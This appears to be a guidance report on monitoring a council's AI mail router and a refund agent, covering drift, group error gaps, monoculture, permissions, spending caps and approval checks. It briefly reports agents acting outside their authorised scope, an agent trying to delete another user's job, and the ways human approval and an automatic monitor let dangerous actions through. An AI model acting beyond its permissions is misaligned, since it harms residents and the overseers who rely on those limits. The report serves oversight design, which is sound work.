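Even a dated model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to an OpenAI model still available under the same dated name. Its overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005). Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, although no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. A repeat five weeks later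 found no further detectable change. The study measured bias, which can change without any change in accuracy, and the 2025 records don't show which model actually answered.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI evaluators shape an agent's preferences. Using the same dated version of GPT-4o, the experiment found a strong effect in May 2026 and exactly none in June. The paper calls an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation. But each month had only eight runs, and a fault in the test software could also produce eight zeros in a row. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team had seen no change in that version during the second half of 2025.

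Facchini also found that suppliers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes and retirements, in documents that they can edit at any time. Three of the four models in the original 2025 audit were no longer available in the same way a year later. The council should therefore ask for notice in its contract. It could also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which would change only if the council changed it. Renting such a model doesn't give the same protection, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes in the hourly study affected models of this type.

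### How often an alarm means a real loss

These studies count changes, but an organisation also needs to know how many of those changes do damage. In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had previously tested other kinds of hosted machine learning services and found significant shifts in a third of them. Neither result shows what share of deployed systems become less accurate in a typical year.

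There is even less evidence on input alarms. Rao and colleagues, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, list detecting drift and the lack of reliable ground truth among the barriers to monitoring. They describe performance baselines and alarm thresholds as a gap, and how often to monitor as an open question. They give no figures for how often deployed systems degrade or how often input alarms turn out to matter. Naveed and colleagues summarise a review of monitoring in health care that also found little evidence or practical guidance.

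Most input alarms will probably not reflect a real loss of accuracy. Suppose the council tests its mail once a week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. It will get between two and three false alarms a year. If accuracy really falls once a year and the test has a 60% chance of detecting it, fewer than one alarm in five will be real. If the council tests each of the twelve offices' share of the mail separately at the same 5% risk, it will get about 31 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in fifty will then be real, and people soon stop investigating alarms that are so often false.

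The council can improve on this guess by recording whether the error rate has risen each time an input alarm goes off. To find out, a clerk checks an extra 200 messages of the kind that has become more common, which costs about 80 euros. The council would learn more about its own alarms from a year or two of these records than from the published research.

### A minimum set of checks

A low-impact system doesn't need every monitoring tool on the market. Four checks together can detect changes in inputs, models and error rates, because each misses something that another can detect.

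| Check | How often | New inputs | New right answers | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Weekly, and at each version change | No | No | Yes |
| Share of outputs by office | Daily | Often | No | Often |
| Audited error rate | Daily | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints and reversals | Daily | Often | Often | Often |

The fixed test set contains perhaps 500 old messages with settled answers, including many difficult and urgent ones. The council runs them through the AI once a week, and again before accepting a new version if the supplier announces it in advance. Since the messages never change, any change in the results must come from the software. The set doesn't test how the AI handles new kinds of mail, and its answers go out of date when offices merge. The AI could then get a perfect score for sending messages to a closed inbox, so someone has to update the answers whenever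 the offices' duties change.

Some answers change from one run to the next even if the model is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively. The council should therefore run its set of 500 questions several times at the start. If about 15 answers normally change between runs, 17 changes after an update would be normal, but 40 would need an explanation.

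The total score can stay the same even when individual answers change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Google's Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly both before and after a version update, but not the same seven. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar shift in a hosted model between June and August, when one component of its bias halved and a related one did not change. The council should therefore compare the answers message by message. If 40 answers change, 30 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 400 tries. If 20 change in each direction, the score stays the same, but the 20 new mistakes might all be in messages about evictions.

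The share of mail going to each office is very easy to track and reveals a gross fault within hours. If the AI starts sending a fifth of the mail to the parking office, the fault is obvious without a statistical test. Of the four checks, only the audited error rate, ideally plotted on a cumulative sum chart, measures how often the AI misroutes mail, which is what the council most wants to know.

Complaints and reversals are a poor measure of the error rate but a much better sign that it has changed. Suppose the offices forward 100 misrouted messages on a normal day, about half of the true total. If the error rate doubles, they will forward about 200 the next day. Even if the normal count varies by 20 or so from day to day, the council will notice the increase immediately. The audit needs more than a week to detect it because it covers only 1% of the mail, while the forwarding log covers all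 of it.

The log also misses some errors. Nobody forwards a message from the spam folder or a closed inbox, and a busy office may stop recording the messages it forwards. A sudden fall in reversals therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

For each check, the council writes down the normal range, the level that sets off an alarm and the name of the person who receives it. The boundary should state what that person may suspend. That person also needs a deputy, because if a cumulative sum crosses its limit on the first day of the summer holidays, 200 extra errors get through each day until somebody reads the alarm.

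## Harms that show only across many outputs

The council judged its ordinary mail low-impact because misrouting delays one resident's message by about two days. Each delay can be that small and the delays together can still do serious harm. A two-day delay once every few years is a nuisance, but a family that waits two extra days every time it writes to the council, and to every other public body with the same software, gets a worse service than its neighbours. The reach test in classification concerns how many people one fault could affect, but much of the answer can be learned only once the system is running.

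### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose a tenth of the council's 10,000 daily messages come from people writing in a second language. If the AI misroutes 6% of these and 1.6% of the rest, it makes 60 + 144 = 204 errors a day, and the overall error rate is still about 2%. If it misrouted only 1.6% of the second-language messages, their writers would face 16 errors a day instead of 60. The extra 44 errors a day lead to 11,000 late answers a year.

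A week's audit can't find this gap reliably. Only about 50 of its 500 messages come from second-language writers, and those 50 contain three errors on average. In about one week in five, the checkers will find one error or none, and the group will seem to get the same service as everyone else. Even three errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 17%.

About 210 of a month's 2,100 messages come from the group. These contain 12 or 13 errors, compared with about 30 in the other 1,890. The gap of 4.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, and a standard test would detect it in roughly nine months out of ten. If the council can identify the group's messages beforehand, it can use half of each day's checks on them and measure the gap just as precisely in one week.

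Britain's online passport service had a gap of this kind. Its software tells applicants whether their photo meets the rules, and a mistake looks minor because they can take another picture. They can also override the result, though DIGIT reports a concern that a warning on the website discourages them from doing so. The BBC's *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020) found that the software failed darker-skinned women more than twice as often as lighter-skinned men. One student, Elaine Owusu, uploaded five different photos, and the software wrongly told her each time that her mouth looked open. The Home Office's research had identified a problem with very light and very dark skin, but "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy", according to Bailiwick Express' *Home Office admits it knew passport photo checker had issues dark skin*.

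Language models have similar gaps. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models by placing short biographies of invented users before test questions. All three were less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described a non-native English speaker. Those models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies, which were close to caricature, may exaggerate the result.

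Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Lost in Translation*. They had a model translate real requests that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese, putting each into English at several levels of fluency, and gave a sample to 34 freely downloadable models. They scored fluency from 1 to 4 on five aspects, such as organisation and spelling. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each extra point on an aspect, and about 0.21 points higher when the model was ten times as large. An AI judge graded the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

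*Script Gap* (2025) is closer to the council's work than these writing tasks. It tested models on sorting health messages from India by urgency. The models classified some routine pregnancy questions correctly in English or in an Indian script, but tended to label the same questions "Insufficient Information" when the Indian language was typed in Latin letters.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

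The council probably doesn't know who writes in a second language, and could estimate this only roughly from the text. When Zhou and colleagues tested their fluency scores on 656 texts by learners of English, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the writers' known level.

A rough estimate of who is writing in a second language makes the gap look smaller. Suppose a fluency score picks out 1,000 messages a day, but only 600 of them come from second-language writers. The error rates would then be about 4.2% for the messages it picks and 1.8% for the rest, so a true gap of 4.4 points would be measured as 2.4 points. A small measured gap is therefore weak evidence that the two groups get equal service.

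Guessing a writer's first language is even riskier, because many people now use AI to polish their messages. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), GPT-4o often predicted Spanish when paraphrasing had removed most of the clues, and Qwen, a Chinese model, tended to predict Chinese.

The council can test the wording itself, without guessing about anyone. It takes 500 old messages with settled answers, has language teachers rewrite them as a learner might, and counts how many more of the rewritten messages the AI misroutes than of the originals. Because the requests stay the same, any extra errors must come from the wording. The test can't show how many residents the problem affects, but the council can run it before release and needs no personal data beyond the old messages.

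### One fault repeated in every similar case

In 2024, the British tax authority, HMRC, ran a pilot that matched Child Benefit records with travel data to find claimants who had left the country, and in August 2025 it began a much wider rollout. The software matched records rather than learning from examples, but a faulty AI repeats its mistakes in the same way. Stopping a family's benefit payments is not low-impact, but the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden.

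People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border looked as if they had never returned. During the pilot, staff first checked payroll records for signs of a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check for the main rollout, partly because it considered the check too complicated for its temporary staff. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payment at the start of each. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. One mother lost hers after five days in New York (BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*).

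The rollout succeeded by its main measure, saving an estimated 60 million pounds. The enquiries also reached fewer than 0.4% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit. But HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible claimants had waited for their money to resume. An organisation therefore needs to track total harm as well as the error rate. If the council took over its neighbours' mail and handled 40,000 messages a day, its error rate could fall to 1.5% while late answers rose from 200 to 600 a day.

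A repeated fault can be too small to show on the council's charts. Suppose a housing association redesigns its form for reporting damp, and the AI starts sending all of them, 30 a day, to the parking office. The error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, which neither the weekly chart nor the cumulative sum is likely to detect for months. About six of the forms turn up in a month's audit, among some 42 other errors. An auditor who sorts the errors by sender, form and street, instead of only counting them, will see that these are nearly identical and can prevent 30 errors a day with a single correction.

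### Many organisations relying on the same model

If many organisations use the same or similar software, known as algorithmic monoculture, a person failed by one of them may be failed by all. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because organisations sharing the rule fail in the same cases.

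*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. Suppose the council and the local health service each misroute 2% of messages. If 10,000 residents write once to each, about four would have both messages misrouted by chance. If the actual number is 60, the ratio is 15.

The council can calculate the same ratio for residents who write to it twice. Its language gap alone would raise the expected number from four to only about six, so a count of 60 would probably have a more specific cause, such as an unusual address or a recurring problem that the AI misreads. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the pattern in commercial services, where a failure by one model made it more likely that all the others would fail the same user.

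Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong, but so were more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

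Some of this agreement may arise only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get all of the easy half of a test right and 60% of the hard half. Each is wrong on 20% of the questions, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that both will be wrong on 4%. Even if the models are unrelated, the real figure is 8%, because all their errors are in the hard half. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the excess agreement disappeared after allowing for difficulty, and that some pairs of models then agreed less than expected.

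However, Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after more varied models were added. The cause makes no difference to a resident whose message fails everywhere, but it matters to the council, because a different supplier might fix a shared defect but wouldn't make a confusing message clearer.

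The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Pymetrics's models (not language models) judged applicants by how they played online games. Of the people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% all four times. They rejected 42% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of these people would have been rejected all four times. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the models rejected 4% every time.

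For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that had sent made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere matched chance. But the experimenters designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much of the pattern is due to the shared vendor.

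The hiring data also show why checking a group's average isn't enough. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the American rule of thumb of at least 0.8. But about 11% of individual positions failed that test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The researchers think the true extent is larger, because about 60% of all applicants hadn't stated their race. The council should likewise measure its language gap separately for each office.

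If an AI writes text instead of choosing an office, the council should also measure how varied its outputs are. Kim and colleagues cite research in which a language model's code varied less than the code it had learned from. One reply that sends a resident with damp walls to a particular advice line may be good, but 300 such replies a day could overwhelm the line. A simple check is to compare the share of AI replies that give the most common advice with the same share in the replies staff wrote before.

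### Outputs that shape later data

An AI's outputs can become training data for its next version. Pymetrics trained each model on at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role. If the employer had hired mostly people whom an earlier model recommended, the next model would learn to prefer similar applicants, and those rejected would never get to show they could do the job. Such a feedback loop was clearly possible, but Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether it changed anyone's chances. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a related theoretical argument that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate and learns too little about the others.

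The council would create such a loop by retraining its AI on last year's routing. Offices forward only about half of the misrouted messages, so the other 100 a day would enter the training data as correct examples. The council can prevent this by training only on messages that a person has checked, such as those in its audit sample.

Residents' behaviour can also hide a problem. If 200 of the 1,000 people who write to the council in a second language each day give up and stop writing, the overall error rate falls from 2.04% to 1.96%. The rate falls because the AI handles fewer messages from the people it served worst, so the council should track how many messages each group sends.

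### Whether people would do better

Human decisions are biased and inconsistent too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which native English speakers judged non-native speakers less intelligent, competent and trustworthy. The council's sorters misroute 3% of the mail overall. If they misroute 8% of second-language messages, the AI's 6% error rate on those messages is an improvement even for the group it serves worst.

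Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture more directly. If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the results come from one ranking. Monoculture also had some benefits in Kim and colleagues' simulated job market. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled the chance of a job under a shared model but raised it about sevenfold when firms chose at random, so the shared model gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere.

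The argument about numbers depends on scarcity, but routing one person's letter correctly doesn't take a place from anyone else. Suppose a million people each write to three public bodies, and each body misroutes 2% of messages. If the mistakes are independent, about eight people will have all three messages misrouted. If all three bodies make the same mistakes, 20,000 will.

The claim that one system is easier to correct has some support. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first problems, and later restarted with only 50 new cases a week. Changing the habits of thousands of officials would probably take much longer. But journalists were the first to expose the wrongful suspensions, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. The passport office was slower to correct its photo checker, which had been running since 2016. The press exposed the checker's bias in 2019,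 but the office still hadn't installed the updated software in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *UK still to apply updates to biased biometric passport scanning software*.

The council can find out which side is right about its own mail by comparing the AI with the sorters on the same second-language messages. It needs roughly 2,500 such messages to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 8%, far more than the 160 or so in its original shadow run. It should also count how often the AI and the sorters each make repeated errors with the same resident, and record how long every known fault takes to correct. If the sorters misroute only 3% of second-language messages, the AI has doubled errors for that group while nearly halving them for everyone else.

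## AI agents that act without approval

So far the council's AI has only picked an office for each message, so its worst mistake is sending a message to the wrong inbox. Now suppose the parking office wants an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps and uses software tools to act. It would handle 200 messages a day about parking permits. If a resident has paid twice, the agent would find both payments, refund one if it is no more than 20 euros, and write to the resident. The worst mistake the agent could make would depend on what its tools allow it to do.

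### Action space and autonomy

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guide to agents, now in version 1.5, distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that can search all of a company's files but can't change any has a small action space and a lot of autonomy, while one that can change files and browse the web, but needs approval for each step, has a large action space and little autonomy.

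IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the power to change things and reversibility among the factors that determine how severe a harm could be, and treats autonomy as a factor in how likely it is. The six tests of impact therefore have to cover everything an agent can do, not just its assigned task. The parking agent's task is to refund permit fees, but if its login opens every resident's file, its worst plausible error is disclosing the address of someone in hiding.

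In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, so an agent with a modest task isn't necessarily low-impact. Agents also overstep in smaller ways in everyday work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job", a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have belonged to someone else.

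IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | What a person has to approve |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as a payment or a change to a database |
| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps and failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though someone may audit the actions later |

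A person who approves every action is reviewing each one individually, but if they only observe, the agent is operating without review. These levels come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the essay as having a fifth level, in which the agent leads the work but consults the user for expertise and preferences. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can choose different levels for agents with the same capabilities. The council can likewise buy a very capable agent and give it little autonomy.

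### Setting the boundary by action

The council can set a rule for each action rather than one level for the whole agent, because looking up a payment and cancelling a permit carry very different risks. Each rule can depend on whether the action only reads information or changes something, whether its effects reach outside the council, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Where it has an effect | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
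|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file of the resident who wrote | Nowhere | Nothing to undo | Allowed |
| Read other residents' files | Nowhere, unless the agent discloses them | Not a disclosure | No access |
| Add a note to the resident's file | Inside | Yes | Allowed, up to 400 a day |
| Send a standard reply to the address on file | Outside | No | Allowed, one per message |
| Refund up to 20 euros to the original card | Outside | Seldom | Allowed, with a daily cap |
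| Refund more than 20 euros | Outside | Seldom | A clerk approves |
| Refuse a refund | Outside | Only if the resident objects | A clerk decides |
| Cancel a permit | Both | Yes, but perhaps after a fine | A clerk approves |
| Delete a record | Inside | No | No access |

IMDA gives payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need approval, but its third level requires approval only for payments above a set amount. Exempting small refunds makes sense because the council bears the loss and can afford it. A wrong reply can hurt the resident, who may park believing her permit is valid and get a fine, so the agent may send only standard texts.

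Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its own IT department in a similar way. It scores each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether human review is feasible. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. A reviewer audits some of these biweekly. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

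Dayos describes the automated group as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests and password resets. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, the company can withdraw it, but that person may already have read information they shouldn't have seen.

### Limits in permissions and limits in instructions

The council could write "never refund more than 20 euros" in the agent's instructions, or it could have the payment system reject any larger refund. The instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even when a resident writes a message designed to make it break the rule. The payment system would block a larger refund even if the model tried to issue one.

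IMDA therefore prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces with fixed rules, but accepts that a second AI model can be the better safeguard where a risk is hard to put into a rule, as with harmful language. Jarmak likewise argues that how far damage can spread depends on what the agent is able to do, which a warning in its instructions doesn't change. She cites a database incident in which one failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. An organisation that considers deletion reversible because it keeps backups should check that the agent can't delete the backups too.

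Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes an agent that handles much larger sums by running the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that ceiling and the other limits, and blocks any action outside them. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing that information.

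### The largest possible loss

A limit of 20 euros per refund doesn't limit the total. If a fault made the agent pay 20 euros on each of its 200 daily messages, the council would lose 4,000 euros a day. If the agent got stuck repeating refunds, the loss would have no limit. A resident owed nothing could also collect 200 euros through ten separate refunds. The council therefore needs a limit per resident and a limit on the total.

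Suppose about 15 refunds a day are normal, averaging 12 euros, or 180 euros in all. The council sets the daily cap at 500 euros, and a finance clerk checks the refunds against the double payments every working morning. The largest possible loss is

daily cap × number of daily caps the agent can spend before someone stops it.

If the fault begins just after Friday's check, the agent can pay out the full 500-euro daily cap for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday before the clerk arrives on Monday, for a maximum loss of 2,000 euros. Over Easter, from Thursday's check to Tuesday's, it could pay out six daily caps, or 3,000 euros. If the payment system holds refunds on days when nobody checks them, the maximum falls to 1,000 euros in both cases, but some residents wait a few days longer for their money.

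The payment system has to enforce the cap and count every refund toward it. If four copies of the agent each had their own 500-euro cap, the maximum would be 2,000 euros.

A cap also does little to limit a small, steady error. If the agent wrongly pays out 100 euros each working day, it stays far below the cap but costs the council 25,000 euros in a year unless the clerk notices. The 2,000-euro limit also applies only to refunds. The harm from a wrong reply or a leaked address depends on the agent's other permissions.

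### Errors that build up over many steps

If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all 50 steps of a task succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 90% chance of completing a ten-step refund without an error. To complete 50 steps without an error 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

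Both assumptions can easily fail. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would complete 50 steps with no unrepaired errors about 78% of the time. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If they all occurred in a tenth of the runs, the other 90% would be free of errors, even with the same 99% average reliability per step. The 61% figure therefore illustrates the risk of errors in long tasks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

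Some errors do more damage because later steps rely on them. An agent that opens the wrong resident's file at the start can carry out every other step correctly and still refund the wrong person. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure leads an agent to order far too much or too little. IMDA advises testers to examine the whole workflow as well as the final result.

The Singapore bank OCBC has people check its AI agents' work partway through. Agents at its private bank, Bank of Singapore, read a client's tax filings, company reports and property documents, and draft a memo on where the client's wealth came from. A person reviews the figures after the agents assess the documents, and people also give the final approval. The agents start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and they can't make credit, risk or client-acceptance decisions.

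This is individual review, which is appropriate for a bank's background checks on wealthy clients. The same design could also help in low-impact work, because checking once the figures that everything else depends on may be more useful than checking each later step. IMDA's account gives no error rates for the agents or the reviewers, so it doesn't show how well the design works.

### How people use approvals

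Most of the evidence on approvals comes from Anthropic's data about Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in concluding that the agent can safely work with fewer approvals from users.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be right, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, as a programmer at a screen can, and nobody is watching when the council's agent answers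 a message at midnight.

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's engineering post put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the rates alone don't prove that users were careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

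The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the figure probably understates how careful people are with their own files. It is still low enough to affect whether human approval is worth the cost. By the council's break-even formula, spending 0.40 euros to check each refund, when refunds average 12 euros, is worthwhile if more than about 5% are wrong and clerks catch 70% of the errors. If clerks catch only 13.6%, about a quarter of the refunds would have to be wrong.

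Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which a second AI model checks actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. The second model blocked 89.0% of the commands from the experiment. People refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding their approval would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

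The check did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions. At these rates, if 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop about 17, miss 3 and block 40 harmless ones.

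Anthropic says the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to systems in use. It also reports that serious unintended harm was more common in sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in sessions with the automatic check (2.4%). That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode.

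The February study suggests that people could use their attention better by reviewing fewer actions. Of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, the models themselves classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an organisation that required approval only for irreversible actions would ask someone about one action in 125. Reviewers might read those requests more carefully, since the testers did worst after many requests. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single actions, although many of the plan rejections may reflect taste.

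GovTech, which builds digital services for the Singapore government, reduced approvals by limiting what its programming agents could reach. In October 2025 it gave its own employees two agents to use on non-critical systems that held less data, without connections to external tools. During this phase it built central logging and a list of approved connections. It also let users run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, where some commands need no approval. It then began extending the tools to developers in other agencies and planned to include contractors later.

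Starting with a small group and low-risk systems limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. But the lessons GovTech reports from this phase concern network settings, approval fatigue and ease of use. The case study does not include the number of errors or blocked actions, or any standard the agents had to meet before the wider release.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks increase as people give an agent more control. The paper defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and concludes that nobody should build them. It argues that semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

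One reply is that narrow permissions keep most of the benefit and limit the harm, even when nobody approves individual actions. Ghanem defends bounded autonomy this way, citing the final of a 2025 US software security competition that forbade human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. To decide whether a system should act alone, he weighs the consequences, reversibility, time pressure, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone might attack the system. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly includes a level at which an agent acts alone "within a bounded authority envelope".

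The two positions conflict less than they appear to. An agent that can't exceed fixed permissions isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, and the parking agent, which can't write code at all, is a long way from it. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy also needs the action space beside it. In Anthropic's February study, agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, whereas agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. (Anthropic's own model gave the scores.)

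Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger argument if the permissions don't stay narrow. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules effectively allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The reply to Mitchell and colleagues holds for an agent whose limits the user can't remove for convenience, so when the council sets the limits on the parking office's agent, it should also prevent the office from widening them. The reply also assumes that the limits work, and the incidents at the laboratories are a good reason to test them.

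### What to monitor

Auditing an agent's final outputs isn't enough, because the agent can refund the wrong card and then send a polite and correct reply. The council needs a log of every action, with the time, the resident concerned, the model version and the result. IMDA advises that nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure, so the agent shouldn't have permission to change its own log.

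The log should include refused actions. If the agent suddenly tries to open other residents' files, something has changed, even if the permissions stopped it each time. Anthropic's automatic check hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and the council could suspend its agent in the same way. But a log with no refusals doesn't prove that the limits work, so once a month a clerk can use a test account to request a 25-euro refund and check that the payment system rejects it.

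Spending needs an alarm well below the cap. Refunds normally total 180 euros a day, so an alarm at 300 would give the clerk a chance to act before the agent reached the cap of 500. The clerk should also count reversals, such as refunds the council reclaimed and notes staff corrected, and watch for changes in that count, as with forwarded mail.

Finally, someone has to read a random sample of whole runs, from the resident's message to the last action. Checking single steps could miss a refund that the agent paid twice, since each payment might look correct alone. Reading ten runs a day gives a sample of 200 in a month of 20 working days. If 5% of runs go wrong, that is enough to estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The reviewer should compare the agent's actions with the payment records and not rely on its written reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain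 what it did.

Monitoring has to continue when parts of the system fail. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached, and the council could apply the same rule if the log stops recording. The council also has to plan for what happens after someone uses the off switch, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open. If a clerk stops the parking agent after it issues a refund but before it records the payment, the next person to open the file may pay the resident again. The clerk therefore needs a list of unfinished runs and a way to complete or undo each one.

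## Setting, reviewing and moving back the boundary

The council's limits on its AI are so far spread across a filter for urgent messages, a sampling plan, some charts and a payment system. The boundary collects them in one written rule, a single page for the mail, so that anyone on duty can look up what may go out unreviewed and when that has to stop.

| Clause | Draft rule for the council's mail |
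|---|---|
| Cases covered | Choosing one of the 12 offices for messages that arrive by e-mail, web form or scanned letter |
| Cases excluded | Messages flagged as urgent; closing, answering or ranking any message |
| Acceptable error rate | At most 3% of released messages, measured over a month |
| Monitoring | 100 random released messages and the log of forwarded mail every day; the 500-message test set every week |
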